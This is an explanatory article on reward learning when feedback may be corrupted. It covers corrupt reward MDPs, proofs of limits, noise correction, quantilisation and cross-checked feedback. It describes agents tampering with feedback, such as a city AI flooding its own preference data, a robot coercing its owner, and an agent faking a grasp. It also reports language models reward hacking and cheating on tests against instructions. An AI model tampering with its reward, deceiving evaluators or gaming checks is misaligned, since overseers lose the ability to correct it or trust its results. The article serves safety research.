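# Choosing feedback for reward learning when the data may be corrupted: reward numbers, demonstrations and preferences

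## How an agent learns a reward function from people, and where the data can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that scores how well things are going. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. Most of what people want done, such as keeping a house clean or running a city's water supply, has no built-in score, and people find it hard to write a formula for one. Reward learning methods are designed for these tasks. People give feedback, and a program uses it to work out how much reward to give the agent.

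*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward learning as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. People then don't need to comment on every move the agent makes, and a developer can use the same learned reward to train a more capable agent. But the agent's goal depends heavily on the feedback. A faulty sensor, a mistaken or deceived person, or interference by the agent itself can corrupt that feedback, and the agent will then use whatever skill it has to pursue the wrong goal.

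### Basic terms

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the room temperature, say 65°F. An *action* is something the agent can do, here switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks actions; formally, it assigns a probability to every action in every state. One sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. An untrained thermostat switches the heater more or less at random, and over many rounds its policy shifts toward the actions that earned reward.

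What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, and a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent plans.

Chatbot training uses a simplified form of reinforcement learning. In Lambert's description, the user's prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends there, so developers usually leave out discounting (γ = 1). The bigger change is that the reward comes from a *reward model*, a program that turns human feedback into a reward estimate. Textbook reinforcement learning instead treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment.

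A reward produced by people and programs can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes the *true reward*, which is how good a situation is by the standards of the people the agent should serve, from the *observed reward*, which is the number the learner receives.

### Three types of feedback

Suppose a household robot is learning what its owner wants. The owner could give a *scalar reward signal*, a number that scores the robot's current situation or action, by entering 0.8 on a remote control while the robot stands in the kitchen. She could give a *demonstration*, a record of a person doing the task, by clearing the kitchen table while the robot films. Or she could make a *preference comparison*, a statement that one behaviour or outcome is better than another, by watching two clips of the robot and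 picking the one in which it tidied up.

Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations can all train the same kind of reward model. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types of feedback, including these three, and trained a model on each. For ratings from 1 to 10, they adjusted the model until its total score for a stretch of behaviour was close to the rating. For comparisons, they adjusted it until the preferred stretch scored higher. They also treated demonstrations as comparisons, with the demonstration preferred over random behaviour. Each method produces a function that takes a state and an action and returns a number, so an agent trained on this reward cannot identify the type of feedback from the reward alone.

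A person has to know how to do a task to demonstrate it, but only has to recognise a good result to rate or compare attempts. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, recognising a good result is easier than producing one. Where this holds, people can train agents to do work they could not do themselves. However, they will also reward results that only look good.

### The learning loop

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drew a map of the whole arrangement. Their report is a draft, with sentences that break off midway, and they later replaced it with a paper on reward tampering: Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The draft is still worth using for its map, which follows the feedback from the person all the way to the agent's next action:

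1. The world is in some state, and a person observes part of it.
2. The person gives data, such as a number, a demonstration or a comparison.
3. The data train the reward model.
4. The agent makes its own observation of the world, and the reward model turns that observation into a reward.
5. The agent chooses an action in pursuit of reward. The action changes the state, and the loop starts again.

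The person and the agent have separate observations, and neither has direct access to the state. For example, a robot's camera may show a spotless floor while its owner sees dirt behind the sofa. The reward model also keeps learning while the agent runs. An owner who sees the robot misbehave can therefore send new data and change what the robot is rewarded for, whereas a fixed reward function written by a programmer can only evaluate behavior.

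A scalar reward signal is a special case of this loop. Write RP(o | d) for the reward that the model assigns to the agent's observation o after training on data d. If the data are a number r, and the designer sets

RP(o | r) = r,

then the reward model ignores the observation and passes the number straight through. The result is the older arrangement in which a person with a remote control pays the agent directly. It is simple, and it leaves no component between the person's number and the agent's reward that could notice an error. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, such numbers cannot reveal the true reward.

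### Where the loop can fail

For each part of the loop, Everitt and Hutter ask whether it can mislead or be wrong, and whether the agent's actions or something else can alter it.

An agent can corrupt the data by influencing what the person sees. In one real case, researchers were training an agent to grasp an object, and it learned to place its hand so that it seemed to non-expert viewers to be holding the object. The viewers gave their honest opinion of what they saw. In a hypothetical case, an agent slips stories about its own achievements into its supervisor's news feed.

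An agent can corrupt its reward data by manipulating the person who provides it. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose remote control works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends rewards over an encrypted channel. The robot seizes the owner's vinyl records and breaks one whenever the reward is below the maximum. The rewards arrive exactly as the owner sent them, so better encryption wouldn't help. An agent could also drug its supervisor into approving of everything, or plant false memories of good deeds that still deserve a reward.

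Feedback can be corrupted in the **data channel**, after the person has judged correctly but before the label reaches the reward model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) isolates this failure. The source produces a clean label of 0 or 1, an adversary sees it and chooses whether to flip it, and the learner receives only the resulting label. The learner is given an upper limit on the total number of flips. It gets only one label for each run, so it cannot average out the flips by collecting repeated labels.

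The agent can do the same damage without an outside attacker. In Everitt and Hutter's scenario, the city of AItopia puts a system called AIgov in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. AIgov learns what residents want from preferences they submit through a website. While experimenting with a better website, it discovers that it can submit unlimited preferences itself. Soon it approves everything it does, including submitting these approvals. If 10,000 residents each submit one preference and AIgov submits 990,000, the residents supply one per cent of the data. The residents still want the same things, and the reward model still works as designed. Collecting preferences, a richer format than reward numbers, did not protect the city, because AIgov could submit them as easily as the residents could.

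**The reward model.** A designer who wants to save computation might build a reward model with too few parameters to represent what people care about, and more data will not fix that problem. An agent with access to the model could replace it with one that always returns the maximum reward, or overwrite its output.

An agent can corrupt its data by manipulating what it observes. A vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt can point its sensors at the clean part of the room. A surveillance system that earns reward for low crime can black out its cameras. Everitt and Hutter also describe a reward model that has correctly learned that happiness is good but cannot tell a real smile from a fake one, and an agent that persuades its supervisor to have a smile painted on.

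Everitt and Hutter use the term *data corruption* only for failures in the person's view, the person or the channel, since each of these produces wrong training data. Data corruption is any systematic difference between the feedback the learner receives and the feedback people would give if they were informed and free from interference. It deserves separate treatment because the learning loop relies on the person to correct its errors. If a robot fools its own camera but its owner still reports the dirt, the reward model can learn from the report and the trick stops earning reward, at least until the robot finds another. With corrupt data, the owner's report never arrives or arrives wrong, so the owner effectively can't correct the reward model.

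### Noise, honest error, misreading and tampering

Wrong feedback also differs in its cause, and the cause largely decides which remedies have a chance.

Random noise is scatter with no consistent direction. For example, an owner might rate the same tidy kitchen 0.7 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday. Metz and colleagues simulated noise by adding random amounts to ratings, disturbing the states and actions in demonstrations, and reversing some comparisons, mostly those between nearly equal options. Noise is the easiest problem to handle because averaging reduces it. Even lopsided noise is manageable if someone can measure it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can construct an unbiased reward by estimating how often each reward value turns into each other value. For example, if a checker flips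 a yes-or-no reward one time in ten, worthless behaviour averages 0.1 and good behaviour averages 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 restores these averages to 0 and 1.

A person making an honest error is sincere but wrong in the same way each time, as with the hand that seemed to grasp. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates annotators with different error patterns. One gives steady scores close to the truth. Another consistently gives moderately high scores to deceptive trap states, as a partly deceived supervisor would. Another scores those states erratically. The method discounts states where the annotators disagree widely. This can expose a deceived annotator only if others see through the deception. If all of them were fooled in the same way, the method would measure no disagreement.

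Data is misread when the person's feedback is right but the reward model interprets it wrongly. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that learns by watching its supervisor. It takes a certain action to mean that the supervisor wants to stay put, and so badly overrates the place. Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor a leading question, gets the predictable answer "paperclips", and the reward model treats the answer as a real preference. A better reward model would account for the question having only one plausible answer.

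*Tampering* is data corruption that the agent's own actions cause, as in AItopia. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues also covers interference with the reward program and its inputs, but excludes gaming a badly chosen reward. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. The agent did not interfere with the scoring, which the designers had based on the wrong thing.

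These categories overlap, because honest error describes the person and tampering describes the cause. The hand that seemed to grasp was an example of both. Tampering also does not require a plan. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) reports a case from an automated system that probes computer networks for security holes, in which software rather than people supplied the reward. The system's rate limiter, a safeguard that holds back requests under pressure, returned artificial "503" error messages. The reward calculation treated these as failures of the target, which trains a learner to avoid the places the safeguard had protected. In the same research programme, a recording fault assigned rewards of opposite sign to identical behaviour. The learners had already trained on those rewards, so the researchers had to run the whole comparison again. Whether an agent also has a reason to seek out such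 faults depends on which reward estimate it plans with.

### A robot with a faulty shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate reward corruption with a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. Invented numbers make the example easier to calculate with. Let the robot have five rooms to choose from, and let the short circuit be the only fault:

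| Room | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Study | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bedroom | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 |

The 2017 paper models such a fault as a *corruption function*, which maps the true reward in each state to the observed one. The function leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen, hall, study and bedroom, but turns any reward into 1 in the shower.

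With γ = 0.9, a robot that stays in one room permanently gets a return of 10 times that room's reward, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The kitchen's observed and true returns are both 8. The shower has an observed return of 10 but a true return of 0, so a robot that maximises observed reward moves into the shower and stays there. This happens without any scheming by the robot or mistake by its owner. Averaging more readings does not help, because the observed reward in the shower is 1 on every visit.

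## What a reward number can and cannot show

The robot with the faulty shower has five readings: 0.8 in the kitchen, 0.6 in the hall, 0.4 in the study, 0.2 in the bedroom and 1 in the shower. Someone who knows about the short circuit can discard the shower reading. The robot has only the numbers, so what it can conclude depends on what it may assume about the fault.

### The corrupt reward MDP

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each state. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues add the corruption function described earlier and call the result a *corrupt reward MDP*. If R(s) is the true reward in state s and C is the corruption function, the agent observes

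O(s) = C(s, R(s)).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many states, actions and reward levels. Corruption can differ between states but stays the same within a state.

The agent knows only that its corrupt reward MDP belongs to a class of possible worlds, each with its own true rewards and corruption function. *Regret* is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knew its world, including the true rewards, from the start. If the best policy collects 80 over a hundred steps and the agent collects 50, its regret is 30. *Worst-case regret* is the agent's regret in the world of the class where that regret is highest. This standard is demanding because doing badly in one unlikely world gives an agent high worst-case regret, even if it does well in the likely ones.

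### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy's worst-case regret can then be less than half the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have. In other words, a policy designed to fail would do at most twice as badly as the cleverest one. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

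1. Take any world and build a mirror world that works the same way, except that every true reward r becomes 1 − r.
2. Give the mirror the corruption function C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror is then C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C(s, R(s)). Every reading is the same as in the original.
3. A policy chooses actions from what it has observed, so it behaves identically in both worlds. Whenever it earns r in the original, it earns 1 − r in the mirror. Over t steps, its two totals add up to t.
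4. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in the original, and m the lowest. The policy that earns m in the original earns t − m in the mirror, and no policy earns more there.
5. If some policy earns G in the original, its regret there is M − G. Its regret in the mirror is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is.
6. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so in one of the two worlds the policy's regret is at least (M − m)/2. The gap M − m is the largest regret that any policy could have in the original. Starting from the world with the largest gap gives the theorem.

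In the mirror of the five-room house, the kitchen is worth 0.2, the hall 0.4, the study 0.6, the bedroom 0.8 and the shower 1. The sensor is right in the shower and reverses the scale everywhere else. A robot that stays in the kitchen has no regret in the original house but loses 0.8 per step in the mirror, and the reverse is true of a robot that stays in the shower. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two rooms loses 0.4 per step on average in either house, half the loss from staying in the wrong room.

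Over the whole class of five-room houses, every policy has a worst-case regret above the theorem's half. Suppose every room gives the same reading. Whatever the robot does, there is some room where it spends at most a fifth of its time, and the class includes a house where only that room is worth anything. If that room is worth 1, the robot's average regret in that house is at least 0.8. No policy has a lower worst-case regret than moving between the rooms at random, which also reaches 0.8.

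### Five readings and 26 possibilities

Designers usually know something about how their sensors fail. Everitt and colleagues propose a two-part limit on corruption. Some states may be *safe states*, where the designers have ensured that feedback is uncorrupted, such as a laboratory the robot returns to. At most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.

Suppose every room in the house is risky and rewards come in steps of 0.2, which gives six possible values. With no limit on corruption, each of the five rooms could have any of these values, so all 6⁵ = 7,776 reward functions would fit the readings. If q is 1, at most one room is corrupt, and only 26 reward functions fit. In one of them, all five readings are correct. In each of the other 25, one of the five rooms has one of the five values that differ from its reading.

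This is a large reduction, but the robot needs to know the shower's true reward, which could still be anything from 0 to 1. Of the 26 reward functions, 21 give the shower a reward of 1, and the other five give it 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

A robot that gives all 26 equal weight would estimate the shower's true reward at 23/26 (about 0.88) and the kitchen's at 19/26 (about 0.73), so it would move into the shower. It treats the readings as evidence, not as something to maximize, and it allows for the chance that the shower sensor is broken, but nothing in the readings makes the shower more suspect than the kitchen.

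### Why inferring the true reward is not enough

Everitt and colleagues generalise this observation in Theorem 16 of their paper. They compare two idealised agents that start with a probability for every world in the class and update these probabilities as they observe. One agent maximises expected observed reward, and the other maximises expected true reward.

They also assume an easy environment, which makes the negative result stronger. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. Good states are plentiful, in the sense that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half the risky states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

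Even so, in a class of easy worlds with at most two corrupt states, both agents have a worst-case average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 per step.

One example of the construction has ten rooms with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each one step away from all the others. After visiting them all, the agent settles in one, say the room that reads 1. In one world of the class, that room is really worth 0.1, the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. An agent that knew this would earn 1 per step. The learner sees the same readings as in a world where they are all correct, so it makes the same choice and earns 0.1 per step from then on.

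Distrusting perfect scores does not help. If the agent instead prefers a room with an observed reward of 0.7, the class also includes a world in which that room's true reward is 0.1. The proof for the agent that infers true reward requires that agent's starting probabilities to produce a single favourite in at least one world, but nearly all starting probabilities do.

Theorem 16 is about the worst case, so a Bayesian agent may still do well on average. If sensors fail more often in wet rooms, and the designers build this into the starting probabilities, the robot will give less weight to reward readings from the shower and may choose the kitchen. However, the designers have to supply this knowledge, because the robot cannot get it from its readings.

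More readings won't help the robot tell a wonderful shower from a broken shower sensor. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two. Both hypotheses here predict a reading of 1, so the ratio is 1. If the robot starts out thinking that a wonderful shower is nine times as likely as a broken sensor, it will still think so after a million showers.

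The robot learns a room's reward only while standing in that room, so a fault caused by the room affects every reading of its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that when a corrupt state inflates its own reward, the robot never receives data that contradicts the false value. Feedback about the shower that the robot receives in the kitchen could contradict a false value for the shower, and they prove that enough feedback of this kind reveals the true reward.

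### Whether arbitrary corruption is too pessimistic

An engineer might object that real sensors do not reverse the scale in four rooms out of five, and Everitt and colleagues largely accept this. They call the no-free-lunch theorem unsurprising, since observed reward has no connection to true reward if any corruption function is possible. They conclude that designers must state how the two are related.

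The assumption that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount fails in the cases that prompted the research, since the shower has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Assuming that faults are rare and randomly placed offers little protection when a robot maximises observed reward. If one room in a thousand has a broken sensor, a robot that wandered about would spend a thousandth of its time there, but a robot that maximises reward looks for the highest reading, which a sensor stuck at the maximum provides.

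Recent language models provide evidence of such searching. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, describes a growing number of cases in which models from several developers obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring or the set-up instead of solving the task. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and correctly identified them as unwanted by users, so the cause was not a failure to understand the task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes against explicit instructions. Developers track the problem too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a separate note on reward hacking among its task-based evaluations.

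How often this happens varies widely, and it can be reduced. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers. One of these studies tested 13 leading models on tasks that required software tools, and the share of attempts that exploited the scoring ranged from 0 to 22.3 per cent. Tightening the scoring programs cut exploitation from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing success on the tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, concludes that scoring functions must resist gaming by the models they evaluate.

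This is strong evidence against assuming that a capable agent will encounter scoring errors only by accident, though it doesn't show that corruption in practice is as bad as the no-free-lunch theorem allows.

### Correcting errors that occur at a known rate

If the errors are accidental, the outlook is much better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) assume that each true reward level turns into each other level with a fixed probability that is the same in every state. A table of these probabilities, called the *confusion matrix*, then describes the errors completely.

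The two types of error need not be equally common. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 20 per cent of failures and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of successes. If it marks a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0, the corrected reward is

(observed reward − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1),

which turns a pass into about 1.14 and a rejection into about −0.29. With more than two reward levels, the same calculation uses the inverse of the confusion matrix.

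Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, still finds the best policy when it trains on corrected rewards, but it may need more data. Their bound on the data required grows with 1/D², where D is the determinant of the confusion matrix. For a two-level checker, D is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In the example D is 0.7, so the bound is roughly twice as large as with error-free rewards. If the error rates added up to 0.9, it would be a hundred times as large, and if they added up to 1, the correction would divide by zero.

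This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere rules out both the mirror house and the shower. The result also depends mostly on that assumption, not on the correction. With two reward levels, the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so the option with the highest average stays the same. A robot that applied the correction in the five-room house would still choose the shower.

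#### Automatic checkers for language models

The same idea returned when developers began training language models with automatic checkers, or *verifiers*. A verifier may compare an answer with a key, run a program against tests, or use another model to judge the answer. In one common method, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

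In Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, the central quantity is J, the share of right answers that the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. For the checker above, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the same number as D. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, their simplified model of training predicts that p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

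where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the observed rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, training leads nowhere, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays above zero, noise affects the speed of learning but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training a model to write Python programs, and the results changed direction at J = 0 as predicted.

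Real training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise does lower the final accuracy in this case, because it weakens the reward relative to the penalty. They estimate the error rates on answers whose correctness is already known, using a fifth of the training problems, and then correct the rewards on the rest.

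One small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 52.5 per cent with an existing reward model's raw verdicts to 59.2 per cent with the corrected ones. Gains on programming tasks were smaller, from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent for one model and from 8.55 to 8.68 per cent for another. The reward model for the programming tasks passed 53 per cent of wrong programs and rejected 23 per cent of right ones, so J was only about 0.24.

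*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* applies the correction to agents that operate desktop software. A model that can read images looks at the final screenshot and decides whether the agent has completed its task. The researchers set aside a third of their own tasks to measure this judge's errors, separately for each operating system. They then trained one agent per system:

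| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The gains over raw verdicts are useful, but they more likely come from changes in the size and stability of the training steps than from better information about which attempts succeeded. Within one operating system, the correction shifts and stretches every verdict in the same way, and the paper notes that the training method is, on average, insensitive to such changes.

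The correction works only if the error rates add up to less than 1, can be estimated from trusted labels, and stay constant during training. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because a model makes different mistakes as it improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models writing the answers got stronger. If that verifier passed 90 per cent of right answers throughout, J would drop from 0.58 to 0.07, and a correction based on the old rates would be badly wrong.

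### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when reward errors follow a pattern. They trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, where a perfect checker is available, and added chosen errors to a copy of it. They used the copy to reward the models and the perfect checker to measure their real accuracy.

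Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Rejecting right answers written in a certain format had a similar effect, since the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage when the models could trigger the error. In one version, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every attempt then earned full reward, so training had nothing left to improve and accuracy stalled.

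In other versions, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. One word was tied to a harmless habit of phrasing, and the model still did most of its arithmetic correctly, though it stopped improving too early. Accuracy fell almost to zero with another word, which was tied to a habit of inventing the result of a calculation. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker rarely accepted a wrong answer at first, because the model learned to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepted.

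This is the same problem as in the shower example, but in a language model. The experiments used small models, simple sums and planted errors, so they cannot show how common such patterns are in practice. But Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their wider set of studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They also point out that nobody has tested El Mansouri and colleagues' correction against wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger. Preference comparisons show a similar difference between random and patterned errors.

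Some of these checkers may better fit the assumption that rejections are nearly always right but approvals often are not. For example, a program that fails a test is almost certainly wrong, but one that passes may have found a shortcut. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies such verifiers and proposes treating rejected answers as reliable counterexamples and approved answers as not yet ruled out. This avoids rewarding a shortcut merely because it passed. In the house example, though, this approach would only let the robot trust the low reading in the bedroom, so the shower and the kitchen would both remain candidates.

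### Choosing at random among high readings

A designer who cannot measure or describe the errors may still know that corrupt states are rare. Everitt and colleagues show how to use this knowledge with *quantilisation*, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. The agent picks a state at random from all those whose reading is at least some threshold δ and stays in it, instead of going to the state with the highest reading.

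With a threshold of 0.55, the household robot would choose at random among the hall, the kitchen and the shower. Its true reward would average (0.6 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or about 0.47. That is well below the kitchen's 0.8, but a robot that always chose the highest reading would go to the shower and get 0.

The method does better when there are more states. Suppose there are 1,000, at most one of them is corrupt, and good states are as plentiful as in the easy environment described earlier. Set δ at 0.968. At least 3.2 per cent of the states, or about 32, then have readings that high. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3.2 per cent, and every other choice is worth at least 0.968. The average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or 0.94, and the average regret at most about 0.06. In general, if q out of N states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and the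 guarantee is

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

Random choice helps because the agent is no longer certain to pick the corrupt state, which has the highest reading. But the guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads, with its bound rising from 0.19 when 1 per cent of states are corrupt to 0.53 when 10 per cent are. For the guarantee to hold, the agent must also be able to visit every state before choosing and then stay in the one it chooses, and the environment must have plenty of good states. The five-room house narrowly fails this last condition because two of its five rooms, or 40 per cent, are worth less than 0.3, and the condition allows at most 30 per cent.

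In most tasks, an agent cannot collect reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among whole policies. They require these policies to get their reward from different states. Otherwise, the agent might choose at random among a hundred policies that all get their reward from the same corrupted state. For the same reason, the occasional random actions that many learning programs already include do not give the same protection. Everitt and colleagues call the general version impractical because it would have to estimate the value of every policy, and its guarantee is often weak.

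One experiment tested the simple version in a grid world of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The true reward was 0.9 on a few good tiles and 0.1 on the empty ones. With four good tiles, ordinary Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77, although its results varied widely between runs. Its average fell to 0.50 with two good tiles and to 0.05 with one. Choosing equally often between one good tile and the corrupt tile should average about 0.45, so the agent did much worse in that last test than the theory would suggest.

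## Choosing feedback that can be cross-checked

Quantilisation limits the damage from a corrupt state but doesn't identify it. For that, the agent needs different data. With an ordinary reward signal, every state is what Everitt and colleagues call *self-observing*, meaning the agent learns about a state's reward only in that state. It therefore can't use data from other rooms to check the shower's false reading. Their 2017 paper studies feedback that the agent receives in one state about another.

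### Decoupled feedback and the observation graph

*Decoupled feedback* carries information about situations or actions other than the one the agent is now in or now taking. Formally, Everitt and colleagues change one part of the corrupt reward MDP. Instead of one observed reward function for the whole world, each state s has its own, Oₛ. An agent in state s receives a pair

(s′, Oₛ(s′)),

where s′ is a randomly chosen state, possibly s itself, and Oₛ(s′) is the reward reported for s′. The symbol # stands for a blank, which the agent gets if s offers no information about s′. An ordinary reward signal is the special case in which every report about another state is blank.

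A state now counts as corrupt if any report the agent receives there is wrong, whichever state the report is about. Every report received in a safe state is either true or blank, and the limit on corruption is now that at most q of the other states are corrupt. This definition suits faulty sensors, because a short circuit in the shower distorts whatever the robot picks up there, including reports about the kitchen.

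In an *observation graph*, each node is a state, and an arrow runs from s to s′ if an agent in s can receive a report about s′. An ordinary reward signal gives each state only an arrow to itself. When feedback is decoupled, arrows run between states, and the number of arrows arriving at a state is the number of states from which the agent can check that state's reward.

### Two states, then five rooms

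Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives reports that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Because both states give the same reports, an error in either value would mean that both states were corrupt. At most one is, so the reports are right.

An agent with an ordinary reward signal reads the same two numbers, 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, but three possibilities remain. Both readings may be right, the second state may really be worth 0, or the first may really be worth 1. The agent can exclude only the case in which both readings are wrong.

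The five-room house works the same way. Suppose the robot can ask its owner about any room from any room by radio, and the short circuit turns every number that arrives in the shower into a 1:

| Where the robot receives the report | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Bedroom | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, hall, study or bedroom | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

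The robot knows only that at most one room is corrupt. Any reward function that differs from the upper row would mean that the kitchen, hall, study and bedroom are all corrupt, so only one of the 26 candidates that fitted the ordinary readings remains. The robot learns that the shower gives no reward and that it is the corrupt room.

Three of the five reports on each room are enough for the robot if at most one room is corrupt, because the correct reports will outnumber any false one. Two may not be enough. If the robot could learn about the shower only in the shower and the kitchen, it would have one report of 1 and one of 0, and it could not tell which was correct without evidence about other rooms.

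### The condition for learning the true reward

Theorem 19 in the 2017 paper generalises this. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can receive a report about it in a safe state.
- The agent can receive reports about it in more than 2q different states.

The proof of the main step has two cases. A report from a safe state is true by assumption. If the agent has reports from at least 2q + 1 states, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right. The right reports all give the same number, so that number wins a majority vote even if the wrong reports all agree with each other.

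The number of vantage points needed depends on how many states are corrupt, not on their share of the total. In a world of 1,000 states with at most ten corrupt, 21 vantage points for each state are enough. Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would be enough, since the agent can work out which states are corrupt and then ignore them. Once the robot has found that the shower gives a false value for the kitchen, it knows that the other four rooms are reliable. One report from any of them is then enough to establish the value of the study.

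The agent also has to collect the reports. The theorem assumes that it can travel from any state to any other, and the proof has it wander at random until it has received every available report. The expected time is at most

4 × D × A²ᴰ × S³,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the longest expected journey between two states by the quickest route. In a house where the robot can reach any room in one step, the bound is 12,500 steps. The actual average would be about 95, because each step gives one of 25 equally likely combinations of the room the robot is in and the room the report is about. On a five-by-five grid with five actions, where the longest journey is eight steps, the bound is about 76 quadrillion. It proves that the learning ends but is useless for planning. A practical system would have to ask about chosen states instead of waiting for random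 ones.

Under the same conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero over time (Theorem 20). With ordinary reward signals, the same kind of agent has a worst-case average regret of 1 − 1/n.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian agent's average regret per step goes to zero by comparing the agent with a two-stage policy. This policy first explores until it has identified the true reward, which adds at most 1 to its regret per step for a finite expected time. It then runs UCRL2, an existing learning algorithm whose total regret after t steps grows roughly in proportion to √(t log t), so its average regret per step goes to zero. Under its starting probabilities for the possible worlds, the Bayesian agent has the lowest expected regret of any policy. If its regret kept growing by a fixed amount per step in some world with positive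 starting probability, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the two-stage policy, which is a contradiction.

The theorem does not cover an agent that maximises observed reward. Such a robot could have perfect information about the shower and still stand in it to maximise that reward.

### A checklist for four sources

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to four ways of learning what people value:

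| Source | Where the agent can learn about a state | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Only in that state | Only if there is no corruption |
| Human actions that the agent watches | In states a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories | Wherever a story can reach the agent | Plausibly, through many vantage points |
| Careful evaluations | In a safe place, such as a laboratory | Plausibly, through a safe state |

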